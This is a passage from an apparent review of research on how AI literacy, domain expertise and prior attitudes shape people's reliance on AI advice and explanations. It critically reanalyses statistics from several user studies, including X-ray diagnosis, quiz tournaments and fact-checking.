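In Kalff and Simbeck's study, explanations helped managers with high self-rated literacy more than the others on the factual questions. Without explanations, the high-literacy group averaged about 2.25 correct answers across the three columns and the low-literacy group 2.79. With explanations, the high group averaged 2.65 and the low group 2.34. Kalff and Simbeck emphasise that managers with high literacy understood the dashboards less well, and they suggest overconfidence as the reason, but these averages show that pattern only for the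 dashboard without explanations.

The published tests don't compare these changes between groups, but their p-values allow a rough estimate. The high-literacy group's change was better than the low-literacy group's by 1.59 points for important features, 0.83 for counterfactuals and 0.12 for ranking criteria, or roughly 4, 2.5 and 0.4 standard errors. The 1.59-point difference is probably inflated, because the high-literacy managers who later saw important features started at 1.98, well below the other high-literacy managers on the same screen. Kalff and Simbeck suspect a bias in this group. If these managers had started at the average of the other two high-literacy groups, their gain would have been about 1 point instead of 1.37.

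It's less clear why the high group did worse without explanations. Overconfident managers may have answered "yes" or "no" when the screen did not contain the information, but the study did not measure how sure they were of each answer. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They would score high on 15 statements that begin with "I can", rate the dashboards favourably and say "yes" too often to the factual statements, whatever they knew about AI. A knowledge test would help to separate these two possibilities.

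The feature lists had no numbers, so the study can't show whether AI-literate managers would read feature weights correctly. It measured what managers understood about the screen but not which applicants they would have chosen.

### AI students and unlabelled numbers

Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no AI background. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots took identical actions, but one explained its reasons in ordinary language, one only stated its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

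The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. The robot always chose the action with the highest value. The students had already taken exams on this type of learning, but only a few worked out what the numbers meant.

Many nevertheless saw the numbers as a sign of quality. The students found the robot that announced its moves easier to understand than the robot that showed numbers, but ranked the one with numbers as more intelligent (p = 0.011). In their comments, they associated mathematics with logic and said that they could use the numbers to find faults. Ehsan and colleagues consider this faith unwarranted, since Q-values don't show why the robot rated one action higher than another. The students were partly right about finding faults, though, because labelled Q-values would show, for instance, when the robot rated two moves almost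 equally.

People without an AI background were also impressed by the numbers, but for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." As a group, they did not clearly favor any robot on intelligence, but on the other four measures they ranked the robot that announced its moves above the one that showed numbers.

Ehsan and colleagues also compared the two groups and found that, across all five measures, the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about 2.15 times those of the online workers. The difference was clear for understandability, confidence in the robot and willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. It was not significant for intelligence (p = 0.18), the measure that features most in the discussion of misplaced faith.

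The groups were similar in age and education, but students at one university may differ from online workers in other ways, such as their interest in the task. More importantly, participants only ranked the robots and had no advice to accept or reject, so a student who admired the numbers might still have made good decisions with them.

### Captions written by a language model

A designer could have a language model explain a chart instead of teaching people to read it. Truss and colleagues tested this with 128 people and seven charts, including feature weights for one patient's risk of death and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Participants saw every chart with and without a caption by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each caption described the chart, explained how to read it and applied it to the case.

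After each chart, participants rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. Captions raised average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Because these are self-ratings, a person who still mistook a feature weight for a fact about the world could give the highest score for understanding.

The captions' effect on trust was 0.189 points larger for each step up the scale of how often people used AI, but 0.133 points smaller for each step up the scale of how often they used tools for explaining AI models. Both differences are substantial, since the average effect was only about 0.26 points.

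This may be because regular users of AI are more comfortable with text from a language model and readier to believe it, while people who already work with explanation tools need a caption less. This second group also seems to have given higher ratings overall, which leaves less room for improvement. Since 95.3% of participants used AI at least weekly, the first result is a comparison of frequent and very frequent users and can't show how the captions affect people who rarely use AI.

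The captions may also have raised trust without helping anyone read the charts. The language model was instructed to mention relevant gains in accuracy, so the circuit-board caption ended by reporting that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in the original study. That gain is a good reason to trust the system, but reporting it doesn't make the heat map easier to read. The circuit-board scenario was also among those in which captions raised ratings most.

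People did not spend detectably longer on the pages with captions (about 5% longer, p = 0.09), although there was much more to read. Some may have felt better informed after only skimming the text. Testing this would require questions with right and wrong answers, like those Kalff and Simbeck asked.

### Overestimating one's own score

Research on overconfidence often draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied whether this effect makes people ignore good AI advice. They did not measure AI literacy, but their study shows how hard it is to establish that overconfidence causes bad decisions.

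The 249 participants answered logic questions with four options each. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were correct.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
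| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on the AI. However, their method builds in part of the link between overestimation and low accuracy. Suppose everyone is equally good at the task and guesses that they got four of the six right. Those who happen to get two right are classed as overestimators, and those who happen to get five right as underestimators. The overestimators must have lower scores, even though nobody is more confident than anyone else. Because the AI was usually right, people who followed it also tended to score higher, so the gap in switching could arise partly in the same way.

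This also affects their training results. After the first six questions, about half of the participants answered four practice questions with feedback that showed the correct answer and explained any mistake. On the next six questions, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the training helped overestimators and may have made underestimators overconfident or less willing to rely on the AI.

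However, regression to the mean predicts the same pattern. Average accuracy in the study was 57%, and both groups moved towards it. The reported before-and-after analysis leaves out the participants who had no feedback, who could have served as a comparison. On the last six questions, where the two randomly assigned groups can be compared, the training had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.12). The evidence that the training helped some people and harmed others is therefore weak.

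He and colleagues also gave some participants an explanation that highlighted the most important parts of the text. The highlighting had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance, including among people who overestimated themselves.

### Short lessons about AI

Lessons give better evidence about AI literacy than questionnaires do, because researchers can randomly assign people to take them. He et al. describe two such studies. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) reports that lessons about machine learning reduced overreliance among people who performed well, but did not change how much people who performed poorly relied on the AI. In related work by Chiang and others, people who took a brief lesson explaining that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data overrelied less on the AI when it faced such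 data.

It makes sense that a lesson on AI would help good performers more. A person who learns that a model fails on unusual cases may become suspicious of its advice, but still has to find a better answer. On a four-option question, someone who rejects wrong advice and guesses among the other three options is right only a third of the time.

Lessons can also make people too suspicious of AI. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) studied training in which users look for an AI system's errors. Its findings suggest that training meant to show both strengths and weaknesses should not leave users with a bad first impression, because users who underestimate the AI may reject good advice. He et al. likewise recommend that lessons cover both the strengths and the mistakes of the user and the AI.

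### Better critics or just more confident?

One view is that AI literacy makes people better critics of AI, because they know what an explanation can and can't show. Another is that it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The studies offered in support of each view measure different things:

| Study | Measure of AI knowledge | Outcome | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
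| Chiang and Yin | Lesson about machine learning | Following wrong advice | Better critics, if they are good at the task |
| Kalff and Simbeck, change after explanations | Self-rating | Factual questions about the screen | Better critics |
| Kalff and Simbeck, without explanations | Self-rating | Factual questions about the screen | More confident |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Knowledge test and AI course | Rankings of robots | More confident |
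| Truss and colleagues | Frequency of AI use | Self-rated trust | More confident |

The evidence that knowledge of AI makes people better critics of explanations is small, but it comes closer to measuring decisions. Most of the evidence that this knowledge gives people unfounded confidence consists of rankings and ratings, and a person can have good reasons to trust a system more. None of these studies measured both people's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. He et al. compared people's estimates with their scores, but did not measure knowledge of AI.

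Greater trust in an AI could raise people's accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on whether they rely on the AI more and how often it is right.

Both views could be true of the same people. In a hypothetical example, people with high AI literacy are right 70% of the time and 80% confident on average, while people with low literacy are right 60% of the time and 65% confident. The high-literacy group makes better decisions but is overconfident by 10 points, compared with 5 for the low-literacy group. Teaching people about AI would then improve their decisions but make their confidence a worse guide to when they need to check.

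## Domain expertise and the checking of AI advice

A loan officer who has read and understood an explanation still has to judge whether it is sound. In the earlier example, only an officer who remembers that the bank changed its payment system can discount the two late payments. An engineer who could recompute every feature weight by hand but didn't know about the change would find nothing wrong with the chart.

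### Who should gain most

From one user's point of view, cases come in three types. She would get a share s right on her own. On a share m, she could not decide alone but would notice if the explanation were wrong. On the remaining share n, she can neither decide nor check. Suppose that there are two options, that the AI is right with probability p, and that she follows the advice unless she knows better or finds a fault. Then

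accuracy with advice only = s + (m + n)p,

accuracy with an explanation = s + m + np,

and the benefit of the explanation is the difference, m(1 − p).

Invented numbers for three loan officers show what this means when the AI is right 75% of the time:

| Officer | Knows the answer (s) | Can only check (m) | Can do neither (n) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recruit | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.5 points |
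| Two years in the job | 45% | 35% | 20% | 8.75 points |
| Senior officer | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2 points |

An officer with moderate experience gains most from an explanation, because a recruit can't see the AI's mistakes and a senior officer rarely needs the explanation. Beginners can gain more when an explanation makes checking an answer much easier than solving the problem, as in the hard mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, because they can then spot more of the mistakes.

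The formula leaves out persuasion. Like user B in the earlier example, the recruit may agree more often when she sees reasons, which helps her only if the AI is right often enough. The formula also assumes that people can tell whether they already know the answer. A senior officer who is sure of a wrong answer may never look at the explanation that would have corrected her.

### Four meanings of expertise

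The shares s, m and n describe one person facing particular cases, and researchers rarely measure them. They use one of four substitutes, each of which can mislead:

| Definition | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Profession, training or years of practice | An officer with twenty years in car loans may know nothing about farms. |
| Measured skill | Share of cases a person gets right without advice | A high average hides the cases on which she is lost. |
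| Familiarity with the item | Whether she knows the answer to the case at hand | She may think she recognises a case and be wrong. |
| Self-perceived expertise | How good she thinks she is at the task | Her opinion of herself may not match her results. |

Familiarity with the item comes closest to the theory, because a person checks one explanation at a time. Most studies of professionals use credentials.

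### X-rays with advice that was always right

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked 222 physicians in the United States and Canada to diagnose chest X-rays. About half were radiologists. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

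Every X-ray came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. For half of the cases, arrows on the image also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a radiologist on the research team had written all of it. All of the advice was correct. Each physician saw eight cases, and the analysis included six of them.

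The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-specialists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists in particular benefit from explained advice. But they only compared the two significance levels, because their regression has no term for the interaction between specialty and arrows.

As with the meal experiment, the published figures allow an approximate test. The p-values put the two gains about 2.03 and 1.56 standard errors from zero, so their standard errors are about 2.78 and 2.19 points. The standard error of the difference between the gains is

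√(2.78² + 2.19²) = 3.54.

Non-specialists gained 2.25 points more than radiologists, a difference of about 0.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.5). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4.7 to 9.2 points, so non-specialists may have gained much more than radiologists or somewhat less. If the true difference is 2.25 points, a study of this design would need about 4,300 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Gaube and colleagues warn that they recruited fewer physicians than planned and may have missed small differences between the groups.

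Radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and advice they believed came from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for non-specialists. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists substantially too. A specialist facing a difficult image may be like the officer with two years in the job.

The advice was always right, so the experiment can't show overreliance. The physicians said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, and the researchers counted agreement as correct. A physician who agreed every time without opening an image would have scored 100%. The arrows raised c, the share of right advice that people accept, but the experiment couldn't measure r, the share of wrong advice that they reject.

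Suppose the arrows made non-specialists 5.66 points more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis as well as a correct one. Their benefit at an AI accuracy of p would then be 5.66p − 5.66(1 − p), which is 4.5 points at 90%, 2.8 points at 75% and nothing at 50%. If the arrows instead helped them notice that a marked shadow was harmless, the benefit would be larger. The researchers had reason to fear the first possibility, because physicians in their earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong advice.

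The gains of 5.66 and 3.41 points also average over advice labelled as an AI's and advice labelled as a human's. In the regression, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, but only by about 1.31 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labelled as an AI's. That difference is not significant either (p = 0.139), but it makes the benefit of explaining AI advice specifically less certain than the headline figure suggests.

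### When the explanation is wrong

Wrong explanations are a more direct test of whether people check AI advice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 136 people identified birds with an AI's help. The researchers deliberately made some explanations not match the picture, as if the text mentioned a yellow beak when the bird's beak was black. The wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

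The theory predicts this for people who can't check, although "particularly" is a claim about an interaction and needs the test that the X-ray study lacked. An expert who sees that the text doesn't match the bird falls back on her own judgement. That works well when the advice is also wrong, but an AI can give a bad reason for a right answer. The late payments are a poor reason to refuse the loan, yet the applicant's debt might justify the refusal by itself. In that case, an officer who rejects the advice because one reason is faulty makes a mistake that the recruit avoids.

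Wrong explanations can also hurt people's performance after they stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a second experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of written explanations. Those who had received wrong explanations did worse both with the AI and afterwards on their own. A beginner who hopes to learn a job from an AI's explanations therefore risks making worse decisions later, as well as on the current task.

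Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, studied how being able to spot a system's mistakes affects people's opinion of it. Their 116 participants were either experts, who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology (the study of insects), or novices, who knew little or nothing about it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photos of insects and similar animals, each with a label and a highlighted area that supposedly showed why the system had chosen that label. Only 19 of the labels were right. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

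Every five photos, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The order made a large difference to the experts. Experts who saw the errors first trusted the system less, on average, than the other three groups did. Experts who saw the right labels first trusted the system initially, then adjusted as the errors appeared. The novices' trust did not follow the system's performance in this way, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to their inability to detect the errors. The interaction between expertise and order was about five standard errors from zero, so this moderator is much better supported than the one in the X-ray study.

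However, the experiment measured trust, not decisions, and everyone saw the highlighted areas, so it doesn't show what the explanations added. The highlighting also made it unusually hard for a novice to spot a wrong label. An entomologist had marked the parts of each photo that she would use to name the animal, and the researchers then put a wrong label next to some of the photos. A novice looking at a metalmark butterfly labelled "brown argus" saw a sensible area marked on a butterfly. The instructions also told people to consult the explanation when they didn't recognise the animal. Most of the novices studied computing, so the two groups differed in their knowledge of software as well as insects.

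Being able to check the advice had a drawback for the experts who saw errors first. They caught the mistakes, as designers hope, but then kept a low opinion of the system while it was getting everything right.

### Knowing the answer to one question

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recorded familiarity for each question. Their 125 participants had finished high school. They judged whether a language model had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian university entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong.

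One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one of four types of explanation: the model's full chain of reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument written afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Before seeing an answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. These options roughly match the three types of case in the formula.

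People who said they knew the solution were most accurate when they saw only the answer (80%), compared with 62% when they saw arguments for and against. People who could not solve the problem were least accurate with only the answer (47%) and did better with an explanation (51% to 59%, depending on the type).

The paper gives percentages for each type of explanation but not the number of judgements behind them. The table pools the four types, using the whole numbers that reproduce the published percentages:

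| Before seeing the answer | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | 80% (28 of 35) | 72% (44 of 61) | −8 points |
| "I might solve it given more time" | 47% (46 of 97) | 60% (222 of 371) | +12 points |
| "I cannot solve this" | 47% (28 of 60) | 56% (202 of 360) | +9 points |

The people in between gained most, as the formula predicts. But the differences have standard errors of about 9, 6 and 7 points, which are probably too low because they are calculated as if all judgements were independent, and each person made eight. Only the gain in the middle row is clearly larger than chance would usually produce. The 62% for people who knew the solution and saw arguments for and against comes from 13 judgements.

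The comparison group, which saw answers without explanations, is also odd. Half of the answers were right, so people in this group who couldn't solve a problem should have been right about half the time by guessing. They were right 47% of the time, so part of the apparent gain from explanations may be due to their bad luck. Measured against 50%, the gain is about 6 points for people who could not solve the problem and 10 for those who might have been able to. The comparison group also claimed to know the solution much more often than the others (18% of questions against 8%), although everyone was asked whether they knew it before seeing anything that differed between the groups. The comparison group may have included a few stronger or more confident students.

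Participants who said "I cannot solve this" still gained accuracy. The AI was right exactly half the time, so accepting its answers more often would not by itself have raised their accuracy. Unless the gain is due to chance, they must have used the text to tell some right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues chose high-school graduates because such people could follow the arguments without being able to solve the problems, so these participants were not completely ignorant of the subject. A person who had never studied physics might have gained nothing.

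Averaged across all questions, overreliance varied with the type of explanation. People accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. An argument against the answer may supply some of the objections that an expert would think of unaided. However, the drop from 54% to 47% is only about one standard error, so a larger study is needed to test it.

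The top row is hard to interpret because only participants who claimed to know the solution had to enter their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their answers therefore reflect both familiarity with the question and a form of cognitive forcing.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied familiarity by changing the material. They showed 96 people a program that classified images of handwritten digits and explained its choices with examples. Some digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and others came from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Response times differed markedly between the scripts, as did people's ratings of how correct and helpful the system was. The ratings measure perceptions, so they don't show which script led to better decisions. If participants are randomly assigned to a script, changing the material avoids a problem that arises when comparing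 entomologists with computing students, who differ in more than their knowledge of insects.

### Experts who turn down good advice

People who know a subject well tend to trust AI advice too little, while beginners tend to trust it too much. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cite studies, including one by Bayer and colleagues, in which domain expertise lowered trust in decision support and made people less likely to follow it. They also cite research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

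In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes among experts in real competition. The 23 players, who had between one and more than seven years of quiz tournament experience, formed nine teams and played 24 games with AI teammates. For each bonus question, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

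The teams missed good advice in 3.9% of their opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Gor and colleagues conclude that experts rely on AI too little more often than too much. Their more detailed figures complicate this:

| Situation | Missed good advice | Misled by bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| All opportunities | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Team unsure of its answer | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
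| Team confident in its answer | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |
| Team confident, neither AI agreed | 8.3% of 157 | 8.9% of 56 |

The two error rates are calculated over very different situations. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team started with the right answer, at least one AI gave the same answer, so there was little pressure to switch. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time. Teams were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases where they started with a wrong answer, so they had almost nothing to lose by accepting an AI's answer. When a team was confident and both AIs contradicted it, the two error rates were practically equal (8.3% and 8.9%), though they are based on about 13 and 5 errors respectively.

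So the overall rates don't show that experts are generally too sceptical, but they do show where the scepticism occurs. Of the roughly 39 pieces of good advice that teams missed, 30 came when they were confident. Twenty came in the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, so agreement from one AI was enough to make experts stay with a mistake about two thirds of the time.

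The exact percentages are a little uncertain. The two denominators add up to 1,664, but the paper reports 1,440 bonus answers. Elsewhere it reports that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would mean they missed 5.6%.

The way players chose between answers supports the idea that checking AI advice depends on domain knowledge. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what each team mentioned before revising an answer. When the AIs disagreed and a right answer was available, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75% of cases and were right in 91% of those. They relied on the AI's confidence score in only about 11 cases and were right in about half of them. They relied on an explanation in about 10% of cases and were right in 83% of those.

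Experts also judged explanations partly by surface features. Quotation marks in an explanation were the best single predictor of whether a team would choose it, but a poor predictor of whether the answer was right. Researchers had a language model rate how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and these ratings predicted correctness much better, but not the players' choices. The AIs in this tournament wrote their own explanations, which were not varied at random, so the results can't separate the effect of an explanation from the quality of the system that wrote it.

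These players are experts by ordinary standards, yet their teams' first answers were right only 43% of the time, because the organisers had written the questions to be hard for people, AI systems or both. On these questions, the players were more like the officer with two years in the job than the senior one. With the AIs' help, their accuracy rose to 82%.

### People who consider themselves experts

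People can reject advice because they know better or because they think they do. Wolczynski and colleagues asked people to rate their own financial skill and then gave them eight financial decisions, on topics such as retirement savings and credit cards. After excluding people who failed checks, they had 455 participants and called the 115 with the highest self-ratings experts.

The AI always recommended one of two good options, with a written explanation. For one group it gave advice on every decision. For the other, it gave none on two of the decisions, a behaviour called abstention. The researchers told this second group that the AI offers recommendations when its input is likely to be useful, but in fact they chose the two silent decisions at random. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a different option:

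| | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Silence made self-rated experts 15 points more likely to take later advice and everyone else about 5 points less likely. The researchers preregistered the experiment and found a significant interaction between silence and self-rated expertise (p = 0.016 with control variables, 0.027 without). The interaction was also significant when they used the full range of self-ratings.

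In this experiment too, the advice was always good, so overreliance could not occur. The benefit came from people who had started with a poor option, since switching between the two good options made no difference. Among self-rated experts who had started with a poor option, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI advised on everything, even though it never gave bad advice. Acceptance went from 61% to 67% when the AI sometimes gave no advice.

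Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing every recommendation against one's own opinion is tiring. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes stayed silent (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 points. The paper also describes a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using the AI's results because reconciling them with their own reading was too demanding. Novices largely avoid this effort because they have no firm opinion to reconcile.

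The researchers then replaced self-ratings with the accuracy of people's first answers and found no significant interaction with abstention (p > 0.27). They conclude that people's belief in their own competence matters here, but their actual competence does not. This is plausible, but finding a significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for the other doesn't test whether the two interactions differ. Accuracy based on at most eight answers is also a very noisy measure of skill, and that noise shrinks the measured interaction.

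### Two measures for the same people

Studies that recorded more than one kind of expertise allow the fairest comparison of the definitions, because the task and the participants stay the same. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists had 2.2 times the other physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis, but years of practice made no detectable difference. The other physicians had practised slightly longer on average (10.8 years against 9.5). Defining experts as doctors with at least ten years of practice would therefore have grouped the same people quite differently. Among the 140 radiologists described earlier, neither experience nor specialisation predicted who gained from AI.

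Among the quiz teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AIs. The strongest teams tended to reject good advice and the weakest tended to accept bad advice. Teams in the middle balanced the two best, though nine teams are too few to establish this pattern. Teams' use of advice varied far more with their confidence in the particular answer. They missed 16.9% of good advice when they were confident and 1.1% when they weren't.

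Credentials can even reverse who appears to gain most, depending on which cases the researchers choose. The following invented numbers apply the formula to a radiologist and an emergency doctor, with an AI that is right 75% of the time:

| | Easy X-rays: knows / can only check | Benefit | Hard X-rays: knows / can only check | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | 60% / 30% | 7.5 points | 15% / 10% | 2.5 points |
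| Radiologist | 95% / 4% | 1 point | 50% / 40% | 10 points |

An explanation helps the emergency doctor much more than the radiologist on easy images, but the reverse is true on hard ones, because only the radiologist knows enough to see that the AI has marked the wrong shadow. A researcher who mixed the two kinds of image equally would find average benefits of 5 and 5.5 points and might report that expertise makes no difference.

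## Prior attitudes to AI and confidence in one's own judgement

A loan officer who remembers the payment-system problem still has to decide whether to overrule the AI. She should do so when she is more likely than the AI to be right about this case. She rarely knows either probability, so she has to guess both. Her general view of AI influences her guess about the system, and she judges her own chance of being right by how confident she feels. Two officers with the same knowledge and the same explanation can therefore make different decisions.

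### Propensity to trust, trust and reliance

Researchers measure three things that are easy to confuse:

| | What it describes | How researchers measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | A person's general readiness to trust automated systems | Questionnaire about such systems in general | Before the person uses the system |
| Trust in a system | A person's attitude to the system at hand | Questionnaire or rating | During or after use |
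| Reliance | What the person does | Share of advice followed, or of decisions handed over | During the task |

A trust score collected after use reflects both the person and the system. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 trials with automation that was more reliable for some of them than for others. People with a higher propensity to trust ended up trusting the system more, and so did people whose system was more reliable. Each factor was still linked to trust after the analysis accounted for the other.

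Reliance can also mean handing over the whole decision. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose between letting the AI predict a house price and using their own estimate. The odds of handing over were about 54 times as high for people who had seen counterfactuals expressed as intervals as for people who had seen no explanation. Such a large effect probably means many people made the same choice almost every time. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for people's knowledge and experience of AI, but it disappeared when they hid three of the ten facts about the house. Ordinary counterfactuals and feature weights made no detectable difference.

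### Three accounts of how attitudes and explanations combine

An explanation might win over sceptics, who hesitate to rely on the AI because they don't see why it should be right. It might instead reinforce what people already think, with enthusiasts finding reasons to agree and sceptics finding faults. Or it might have no effect on either group.

These accounts predict different changes in how often people follow advice. In the invented example below, the AI is right 75% of the time. Without an explanation, sceptics follow 60% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, while enthusiasts follow 85% and 65%. For simplicity, the explanation changes both rates by the same amount for any given person.

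| Account | Sceptics follow advice | Enthusiasts follow advice | Benefit for sceptics | Benefit for enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over sceptics | 15 points more often | No change | +7.5 points | 0 |
| Confirms existing views | 10 points less often | 10 points more often | −5 points | +5 points |
| No effect | No change | No change | 0 | 0 |

If the AI is right only half the time, every benefit in the table is zero. Researchers using such an AI can't distinguish the accounts by accuracy and have to measure how often people follow the advice.

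Persuasion can also produce a pattern that is not in the table. Suppose every officer thinks she has a 70% chance of being right, and an explanation raises everyone's estimate of the AI's chance of being right by ten points. A sceptic goes from 50% to 60% and keeps her own answer. An enthusiast goes from 85% to 95% and would have followed the advice anyway. Only an undecided officer, who goes from 65% to 75%, changes her decision. A test that compares sceptics with enthusiasts would find no difference in the explanation's effect on their decisions, although it persuaded everyone equally.

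*Adjust for Trust* offers the more hopeful hypothesis that sceptics read a supporting explanation more critically, so it increases their acceptance of good advice more than their acceptance of bad advice. If sceptics followed 15 points more of the right advice but only 5 points more of the wrong advice, their benefit in the example would be 10 points instead of 7.5. The experiment gives explanations when a person reports low trust, and compares this with explaining every time and with never adapting to trust. It measures a person's trust in that one assistant, not their propensity to trust, and this trust can change from question to question.

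Average results fit the view that explanations persuade people better than the view that people read them critically. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment with 320 people, participants followed an AI's predictions more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The type of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants seemed to follow the AI less when explanations were meant to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because they found them unconvincing. These averages don't show whether the people who followed the AI more were those sceptical of it beforehand.

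To find out whether prior attitudes affect who benefits from explanations, a researcher has to measure attitudes before participants meet the system, assign explanations at random, and test the interaction between the two. People who like AI may also differ from sceptics in age, education or knowledge of the task. Researchers can get round this by changing people's views experimentally. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tests whether messages about language models alter how people respond to correct and consistent explanations. It describes the effects on reliance as nuanced, which doesn't favour any one of the three accounts.

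### Trust measured after a fact-checking task

In *Show me the evidence*, a separate study from the chatbot experiment described earlier, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to imagine that they released fact-checks. Each person saw eight claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, gave a certainty score, and was right on half of the claims. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict.

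The researchers randomly assigned people to see an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's certainty, or a sentence that merely restated the verdict and score:

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
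| Trust in the system (10 to 50) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |

None of these differences between the groups was significant. The verdict explanations raised the use of right verdicts by about three points and of wrong ones by about four, so they did not help people tell the two apart. This is consistent with explanations having no effect, but the same average could also result from opposite effects on sceptics and enthusiasts.

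People who trusted the system more followed it more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI's verdict. The trust score came from ten statements, such as "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". The same experiment is a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which calls the score "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

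However, participants rated these statements after they had judged all eight claims, so the score can't show what they thought beforehand. A person who opened the documents and found that they contradicted the verdict would use the AI less and then rate it lower. One participant said that such contradictions made the AI seem less trustworthy. Another described the reverse: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both processes produce the same correlation. People used the AI's verdict less often when they drew on the documents (50% of the time) than when they didn't (64%).

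The correlation is also in doubt. The published overall correlation is positive, but the correlations within the three groups are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). That could happen only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and following, but they were almost the same. Reversing the three signs wouldn't solve the problem, because the overall correlation could then be no higher than about 0.36. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong.

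If explanations mainly confirmed existing views, trust should predict following the AI more strongly among people who saw an explanation. The correlations, in absolute value, were 0.35 and 0.17 with explanations and 0.35 without, so they don't show this pattern. But this comparison is weak evidence, because trust was measured too late and the figures are inconsistent.

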